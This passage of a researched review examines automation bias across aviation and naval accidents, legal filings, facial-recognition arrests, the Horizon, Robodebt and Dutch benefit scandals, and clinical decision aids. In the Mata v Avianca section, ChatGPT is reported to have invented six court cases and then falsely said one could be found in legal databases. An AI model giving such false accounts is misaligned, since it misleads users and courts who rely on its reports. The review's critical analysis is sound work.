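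That is plausible, but they do not specify what information, if any, the operators had that contradicted the system, so it is unclear whether the operators ignored contrary evidence or had none. The operators also had very little time to decide, as the Army warned in its guidance for cases when the system identified a ballistic missile. If they had no real chance to check, the people who designed the procedure are mainly responsible.

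The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has similar automatic functions, but the Navy gives its crews a larger part in identifying targets. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew were under extreme stress, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

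Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct output. According to the more cautious 2024 account, the crew apparently failed to recognise what the system showed. If they misread "climbing" as "descending", they may have trusted the computer completely. That error would resemble the one made by the airline pilots in the simulator, who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

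The Patriot and Aegis cases show that fatal errors can happen whether an organisation favours the machine's judgement or the crew's. They cannot show which policy is safer, because that would require knowing how many correct decisions each produced under similar conditions.

### Automation bias and the other causes

Most of these accidents began with a technical fault or a limit of the equipment. Automation bias can only explain what happened next, when people failed to catch the problem. The table separates it from the other causes:

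| Case | Equipment | Design of displays or controls | Training and procedures | Evidence of automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | Two burned-out bulbs; autopilot working | Brief chime; easily disengaged altitude hold | Little practice with the autopilot mode | Moderate; distraction was the main cause |
| Royal Majesty | Loose antenna cable | Weak alarm; map looked normal | Poor training; no independent position check | Strong |
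| Turkish 1951 | Faulty altimeter | One label for two modes | Manuals left out a crucial fact | Moderate and disputed |
| Patriot | Wrong identification of aircraft | Unsuitable displays and software | Rote drills; automatic mode as default | Plausible, but contrary evidence unclear |
| Tesla, 2016 | Trailer not detected | Weak safeguards against inattention | No required training | Fairly strong |
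| USS Vincennes | System reportedly correct | Crew may have misread it | Crew had the main role in identification | None; the opposite error |

The NTSB concluded that a GPS alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have alerted the Royal Majesty's officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It also concluded that ordinary watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding. Either change could have prevented the accident, so blaming one cause does not reduce the blame due to the other.

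Some well-known automation accidents have little to do with automation bias. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing added software that could act on the flight controls without adequately explaining it to pilots. Pilots who knew so little about the software were unlikely to over-rely on it. On Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut itself off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft amid a confusing series of alerts. Investigators and later commentators discussed whether years of automated flight had weakened the pilots' skills. This is a possible harm of relying on automation, but it differs from trusting a wrong instruction.

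### The dispute over complacency

Investigators often explain missed warnings by calling the crew complacent. Dekker and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objected to this in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. In their view, the word replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also argue that claims about complacency cannot be proved wrong, and that people extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

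The second objection is the most serious for accident reports. If an investigator concludes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular and would fit any missed warning. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the related point in 2000 that even a person who checks each instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong, so a missed signal does not prove that they checked too little.

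How an accident is explained also affects the remedy. If complacency caused the Turkish Airlines crash, the natural response is to tell pilots to be more vigilant. Dekker criticised the manufacturer's advice after the accident for relying on vigilance while leaving in place a design in which a single faulty altimeter could cut engine thrust.

Defenders of concepts such as trust in automation and mental workload reply that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can define them in measurable terms. At least some predictions about complacency are testable. For example, the 1993 simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues could have found that constant reliability made no difference to how many failures people caught.

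This reply answers the objection for experiments, but it does not justify every use of the word after an accident. An investigator needs evidence, independent of the outcome, of how people checked the automation. In the Royal Majesty case, the officers' charts and testimony showed that they had plotted positions from the GPS hour after hour, long before the ship was in danger. In the Turkish Airlines case, the main evidence is about half a minute of falling speed during a busy approach, far too little to establish how the pilots normally monitored the automation.

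Two decades later, the two critics returned to the field's assumptions in *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024). One of its themes is the difference between work as people imagine it and work as people do it. The Royal Majesty's hourly plots illustrate this difference. The captain required them as an apparent check on the navigation system, but they only copied its output. The officers were diligently carrying out a check that could not work, and calling them complacent would miss this.

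### Hindsight, selection and the making of reports

To guard against hindsight, Dekker distinguishes data that were physically available from data that a busy person could realistically have observed. A fair judgement of overreliance has to rest on what the person could have observed. The chime on Eastern 401 was available, since the voice recorder picked it up, but it lasted half a second while the crew were absorbed in another problem. The reports on the Royal Majesty were much easier to observe, because the lookouts spoke them aloud to the officer in charge.

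Investigators also depend on survivors' accounts. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. on the day of the grounding and found that their positions were about a mile apart. By then the ship was many miles off its route, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks. The officer may have misremembered or had a reason to protect himself.

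A more basic problem is selection, because accident investigations cover only cases that ended in an accident. The Royal Majesty's navigation system had worked well for three and a half years. If its officers had the same habits throughout that time, those habits led to no accident for investigators to study. Similarly, we cannot tell from the fatal Tesla crashes the regulator examined whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous without knowing how far people drove with and without it in comparable conditions.

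Near misses often go unreported. The Dutch Safety Board found several times more false altimeter readings in flight data than in pilots' reports. Crews did not report two similar incidents shortly before the Turkish Airlines crash because the fault did not recur. In 2008 the airline's safety department received 550 reports from cockpit crews, none of which mentioned the altimeter problem. Crews who noticed the fault and dealt with it are therefore largely missing from the evidence, which makes it impossible to calculate how often pilots fail to catch it.

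Official reports can also change before publication. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the Board left most of Dekker's study out of its final report after comments from American parties that included Boeing. The Board published the study the day after that investigation appeared, according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. The NZ Herald reported that the NTSB official who had led the American team said it was not unusual for investigators to change a report after comments. The final report still criticised Boeing, but readers in 2010 saw much less of the case that the crew's mistake was understandable.

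Accident reports do not provide fully independent support for the experiments. To explain the behaviour of the Royal Majesty's officers, the NTSB cited research by Mosier and Skitka on automation bias and by Parasuraman and colleagues on complacency. Its finding of overreliance rests partly on their theories, so researchers who cite the grounding as confirmation of those theories are counting some of the same evidence twice. Physical facts such as the charts, the ship's position and the unused Loran-C readings do not depend on any theory of why the officers trusted the map.

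## Case records from courts, police and public agencies

Accident investigators mainly want to prevent future accidents. Courts and public inquiries also have to decide who was at fault, and they can make people explain under oath why they trusted a system. These explanations are useful evidence, but someone who faces a fine or the end of a career has good reason to describe recklessness or dishonesty as an honest mistake.

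### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal decisions that extended the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he had never used before, for cases that supported his argument. It generated six that did not exist, and he cited them in a brief filed in March 2023.

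*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) documents how much evidence Schwartz had that the cases ChatGPT gave him were fake. He knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. He searched for one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and submitted it to the court anyway. He testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases either. In April the judge ordered copies, and Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* text began with a lawsuit over one man's death and then switched to a different man, whom an airline had denied boarding. Another of the invented decisions cited itself as a precedent.

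Schwartz relied on ChatGPT too much, since he had contrary evidence and could easily have checked. But automation bias explains the original brief much better than his later conduct. Castel did not believe that Schwartz still trusted the cases in late April, and found that he had acted in bad faith. By then Schwartz may have been acting more to protect himself than out of trust in ChatGPT.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that he could find the case in the main legal databases. This was not an independent check, because the reply came from the same system as the original answer. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty had the same flaw, since their positions were copied from the faulty GPS. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the brief, relied too heavily on a person. He read the brief for style and looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz,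 a colleague of more than 25 years.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. By its count, 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

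The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases. Lee classified 64% as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and another 18% as involving lawyers acting for others. People without legal training may not know where to look up a case or how to judge whether it supports their argument, so their mistakes are weaker evidence of automation bias than lawyers' mistakes.

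In one of the most serious cases of 2026, the lawyer Stephen Aarons handled the murder appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, whom a New Mexico court had sentenced to life in prison. According to Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from nonexistent witnesses, including police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief also attributed false testimony to real people and misrepresented two earlier decisions.

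Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before he signed the brief. The material he had given to ChatGPT contradicted the brief, and he could have searched the transcript for an invented officer's name in seconds. The New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and struck out all the briefs in the appeal. Sandoval's new lawyer, a public defender, will have to file new ones.

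Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. The justices found this hard to accept, since the Mata case had made the problem well known three years earlier. Lawyers evidently still make the mistake despite the publicity. The number of such mistakes is rising, but more lawyers now use AI, so the increase does not show that the average user has become more careless.

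Some lawyers rely on AI through other people. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that two California immigration lawyers admitted they had not vetted citations used by unlicensed brief writers. An immigration appeals board later imposed a matching suspension from its own courts on one of the two. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, based the suspension on both the invented material and the lawyer's false statements about his use of AI.

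Courts have also punished lawyers who used products made for legal research. A lawyer who pays for such a product has better grounds for trusting it than Schwartz had for trusting a new chatbot, but these products also invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products, though newer versions may do better.

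How a lawyer responds to a questioned citation can matter as much to a court as the original mistake. In Ohio, a federal judge gave attorney Arleesha Wilson a chance to produce four cases that the city of Cleveland said did not exist. She submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions and admitted using AI only when the judge asked her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026, partly for unrelated misconduct.

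The best-known cases probably overstate how often dishonesty is involved, because a judge has much less to write about when a lawyer apologises at once. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. It can return candidates even if that person is not in the database. An officer then has to find out whether any of the candidates was involved in the crime.

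Robert Williams of Detroit was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a false facial recognition match. Kashmir Hill reconstructed his case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020). In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through the software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photograph. The examiner's report stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

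Detectives showed Williams's photograph and five others to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had seen the theft only on video. Her choice added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the photographs with that video was likely to choose him too.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. During questioning he held the still next to his face and told the detectives it was not him. By his account, one detective said the computer must have got it wrong, but the police still held him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest. They had also not checked his alibi, a video he had posted from his car on the way home from work at about the time of the theft. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

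Before arresting Williams, the detectives could have asked him where he had been or compared him in person with the still. The comparison would have taken very little work, though his alibi might have taken some to confirm after 15 months. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another face match and photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

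The practice behind these apparently individual mistakes can spread through a police force. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes how police in the Florida city treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that one 38-year-old father lost his freedom and $45,000, and that a court separated him from his daughter for a time. If supervisors and judges regularly accept a match as sufficient, they share the fault, because detectives then have little reason to look for more evidence.

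In January 2025 The Washington Post reported at least eight wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States. By June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Most of these arrests became public because the person arrested sued or spoke to a reporter. Someone who pleaded guilty to avoid a trial, or never learned that police had used the software, would be missing from the count.

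### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office scandal involved many more people, and those who used the computer system often doubted it. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches began to see unexplained shortfalls in their accounts. Many called the helpline, but their contracts could make them liable for the missing money, and they could not access the data they needed to trace an error. More than 900 were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

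A change in English law in 2000 made it harder for people prosecuted on computer evidence to defend themselves. Until then, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended abolishing this requirement because it was hard to meet and did little to expose the main causes of error. Parliament repealed it, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

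Such a presumption can be reasonable if the defendant can obtain evidence of faults, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held Horizon's error records. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for these records before a court jailed her in 2010, while she was pregnant, for stealing £74,000 from her Surrey branch. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect required the accused to prove that no money was missing.

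A presumption based on a system's general reliability can also mislead a court when prosecutors select cases because the system reported a problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 branches have a thief, and that software faults create a false shortfall in 50 honest ones. The system is wrong about only 0.5% of branches, but a third of the 150 branches with shortfalls are innocent. The system's overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a court to judge whether a particular shortfall is real.

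Automation bias is a poor explanation for the Post Office's conduct as a whole, although some investigators, lawyers and jurors may have trusted Horizon too readily. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. Concealing a known fault is not over-reliance on a machine, although people who conceal one benefit when a court relies on the machine too much.

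### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used annual income figures from the tax office to look for overpaid welfare benefits. When recipients did not supply other evidence, it divided their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each one. The scheme largely removed the human review that might have caught errors caused by this averaging.

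A student who earns nothing in the first 13 fortnights of a year and A$2,000 in each of the other 13 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If she received benefits in the first half of the year and correctly reported no income, averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. She can clear herself only by finding payslips that may be several years old.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its use of income averaging would not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, also ruled against the practice in several cases. The department accepted those rulings for the people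 concerned but continued the scheme. The error was therefore known, and most of the harm came from managers who kept the scheme running and put the burden of proof on recipients, so training staff to be more sceptical of computers would have changed little.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for checks, and treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications, but Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why the model had selected those applications. They therefore could not judge whether the reason for suspicion was sound.

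Small mistakes could then ruin families financially, because until 2019 the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a minor error or a missing payment. A parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Officials could have spared a family an investigation by rejecting the model's flag, but once they found a small error, they had little freedom to limit the repayment. Over-trust in the model may have contributed to the harm, but the severe rules and the use of nationality would have caused much of it anyway.

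### Experiments on public decisions

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether officials generally defer to computers. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, using a prediction of the teachers' performance and other information that could cast doubt on it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

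In three experiments, people did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert. The participants were members of the public in the first two (605 and 904 people) and civil servants in the third (1,345). This is good evidence against a special deference to machines in decisions of this kind, but it does not show that people resisted bad advice, because they could have trusted both advisers too much. LoDuca, for example, filed Schwartz's citations without checking them. A lawyer who would do the same with a brief written by a machine shows no preference for machines, but still relies on the machine too much.

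The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, and the effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. If officials behave the same way, human review could make a biased system worse, because officials would correct its errors about some groups more often than about others.

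The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Selective adherence by officials therefore remains a serious possibility, but their study of officials did not confirm it. The participants also had no backlog of cases and no manager pressing them to accept the system's output, both of which could matter in a real agency.

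### Why the records give no error rate

Even the count of known cases depends on who is counting. Early in June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's database with the warnings that two legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, attach to US decisions discussing suspected AI inventions:

| Source of the count | Federal cases | State and territorial cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
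| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three counts are fairly close for federal courts, but for state courts the highest is more than twice the lowest. The services may define the problem differently, and decisions by lower state courts are often harder to find. All three counts exclude false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

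Like accident reports, these records leave out errors that someone caught, such as an invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing or a false face match that a detective dismisses. Calculating an error rate for legal briefs would also require the total number written with AI. The 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 would represent about one in 280 briefs if lawyers wrote 100,000 with AI, or about one in 14,000 if they wrote 5 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and neither would include false citations that went undetected.

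Even among the known Horizon convictions, the errors cannot be counted exactly. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions as a group because reviewing them one by one would have taken too long. The government accepted that this might clear some people who had really stolen money, so the number of quashed convictions is not a count of Horizon's errors.

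## Data from systems in everyday professional use

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies also collect data on their everyday decisions. Unlike case records and accident reports, these data include the many occasions when the machine was right or somebody caught its error, and they come from professionals who use a real system for months. But nobody knows when a decision is made which advice is wrong, and often nobody finds out later.

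Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two radiologists each accept 90. One rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. The other accepts all 10 wrong ones and rejects 10 good ones, so overruling the system does only harm. The hospital's log shows 90% agreement for both. Researchers therefore cannot infer automation bias from a high rate of agreement, or good judgement from a high rate of rejection.

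Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the same data fit several explanations. Researchers can work around it if a technical fault made some advice wrong in a way they can reconstruct, if they can compare similar work done with and without the system, or if later events show whether the person or the system was right.

### A computer fault in child-welfare screening

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using public records to predict future harm to the children. If the tool scored the risk that a child would have to leave home at 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

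The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the scores could leave out parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with those the workers had seen.

The workers responded to the tool by investigating more of the riskier calls and fewer of the others, while still investigating about 45% of calls overall. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

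They also used their own judgment, however. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers' later visits to the families supported these choices. The social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

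The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is good evidence that professionals can avoid omission errors. The workers had heard the call, could open the family's records and had done the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Workers investigated most of the calls that wrongly carried the label. The fault usually changed the score only slightly, so many of these families were probably at fairly high risk anyway, and the data do not show how many investigations the false label caused. Below the highest scores, workers also showed much less sign of correcting overestimates than underestimates.

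The fault produced only one kind of wrong advice, scores calculated from incorrect data. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as correct if the model would have calculated it from the right data, but the model can also give the wrong score to a family whose data are complete. Such an error may be harder to catch. A worker who opened the records could see the history that the fault had removed, but those records may contain nothing that contradicts a score properly calculated from them.

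### When judges depart from risk scores

Many American judges see a score estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Reformers expected these scores to reduce jailing sharply. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later studies found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendations. This variation is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to defer to the machine.

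Judges' decisions to override a risk score also affect which defendants benefit from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 working paper on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants grew after judges began using risk scores. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so Black defendants gained less from a favourable score.

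This resembles the selective adherence that members of the public showed in the Dutch experiment on teachers' contracts. The override rates alone do not prove prejudice, because judges also know facts that the score omits. After the tool arrived in Allegheny County, workers investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children, so the racial gap did not widen.

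Researchers could also tell which advice was wrong in Maryland, where people sometimes made mistakes when working out the recommended sentence for a crime. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. They evidently used their own sense of the case, though it corrected high recommendations better than low ones. Because the mistakes were human, the result concerns reliance on official recommendations in general.

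### Drug-safety alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Such overrides look like the opposite of automation bias, and whether they are failures depends on how good the alerts are.

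In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors had overridden about half, and judged from a sample whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. The overrides were appropriate in 92% of the allergy cases but only 12% of the kidney cases, so the override rate alone did not show whether doctors were using good judgement.

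A likely reason for the bad overrides is that doctors get used to dismissing useless alerts, much as Dixon's students came to doubt an alarm that sounded too often. The same doctors could still miss a dangerous prescription because the software stayed silent, but the log of overrides would not record this omission error.

### Breast-screening programmes

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

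If the radiologists had become careless about images that the AI rated as safe, the cancers they missed should have appeared later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The trial's final results, published in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

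The trial is the strongest field evidence on the subject because it assigned women at random and followed them for two years. However, it compared two ways of organising the work and did not measure how individual radiologists responded to wrong advice. Some may have followed it often, but if so, the cancers that the AI helped to find made up for those errors.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose whether to use AI software for each examination. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women in both groups for more tests.

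The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI software for images it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the group without AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

The software guards against automation bias by having the radiologist read the image first. It shows an alert only if the radiologist calls the image normal and the AI classifies it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out through two to three years of follow-up.

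Radiologists, by contrast, see the "normal" tag before they read the image. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. It may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among women whose images the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations with the AI software and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the second rate, they would have found about 36 in the first group. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the tag caused radiologists to overlook 16 cancers, the alerts led to the diagnosis of far more.

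Radiologists may also trust AI less than they trust each other. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed suspicious images before deciding whom to call back:

| Who flagged the image | Women called back | Cancer among those called back |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
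| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists were three times as likely to act on a lone colleague's suspicion as on the AI's, although the women they called back because of the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer as those they called back because of a colleague. This suggests algorithm aversion but does not establish it, because the radiologists presumably called back the women whose AI flags looked most convincing, and cancer may have been much rarer among the 95% they did not call back. Here too, only follow-up of those women can show whether the radiologists rejected good advice.

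Denmark's national programme reported larger gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises caution about audits that compare a programme before and after it adopted AI, because other things can change over the same period. It adds that only one randomised trial, in one country with one AI system, has shown increased detection.

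### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who use an automated aid every day may perform worse when it is off. This differs from automation bias because there is no advice to follow, but it matters to hospitals that rely on doctors' unaided skill to catch the aid's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

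In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

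It is doubtful whether the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which a heavier workload would probably have reduced.

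The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. An earlier meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Something such as a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill too large for the AI to make up for would also fit the results. The researchers could have separated the two effects if the centres had introduced AI many months apart, but they all did so within three weeks of each other, shortly before the suspension.

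Budzyń and colleagues warn, based on the same figures, that other trials comparing doctors with and without AI could overstate its benefit if the doctors have become worse at working alone. After AI was introduced, examinations that used it had better results than those that didn't, but no better than the doctors' results before its introduction.

They suggest that regular use of AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This seems more likely than a real loss of ability, because the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In answer to a different objection, Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much within a few months.

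A Norwegian trial, which began at about the same time, found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
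|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. And because the Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, it could have missed a decline in how many smaller ones doctors found.

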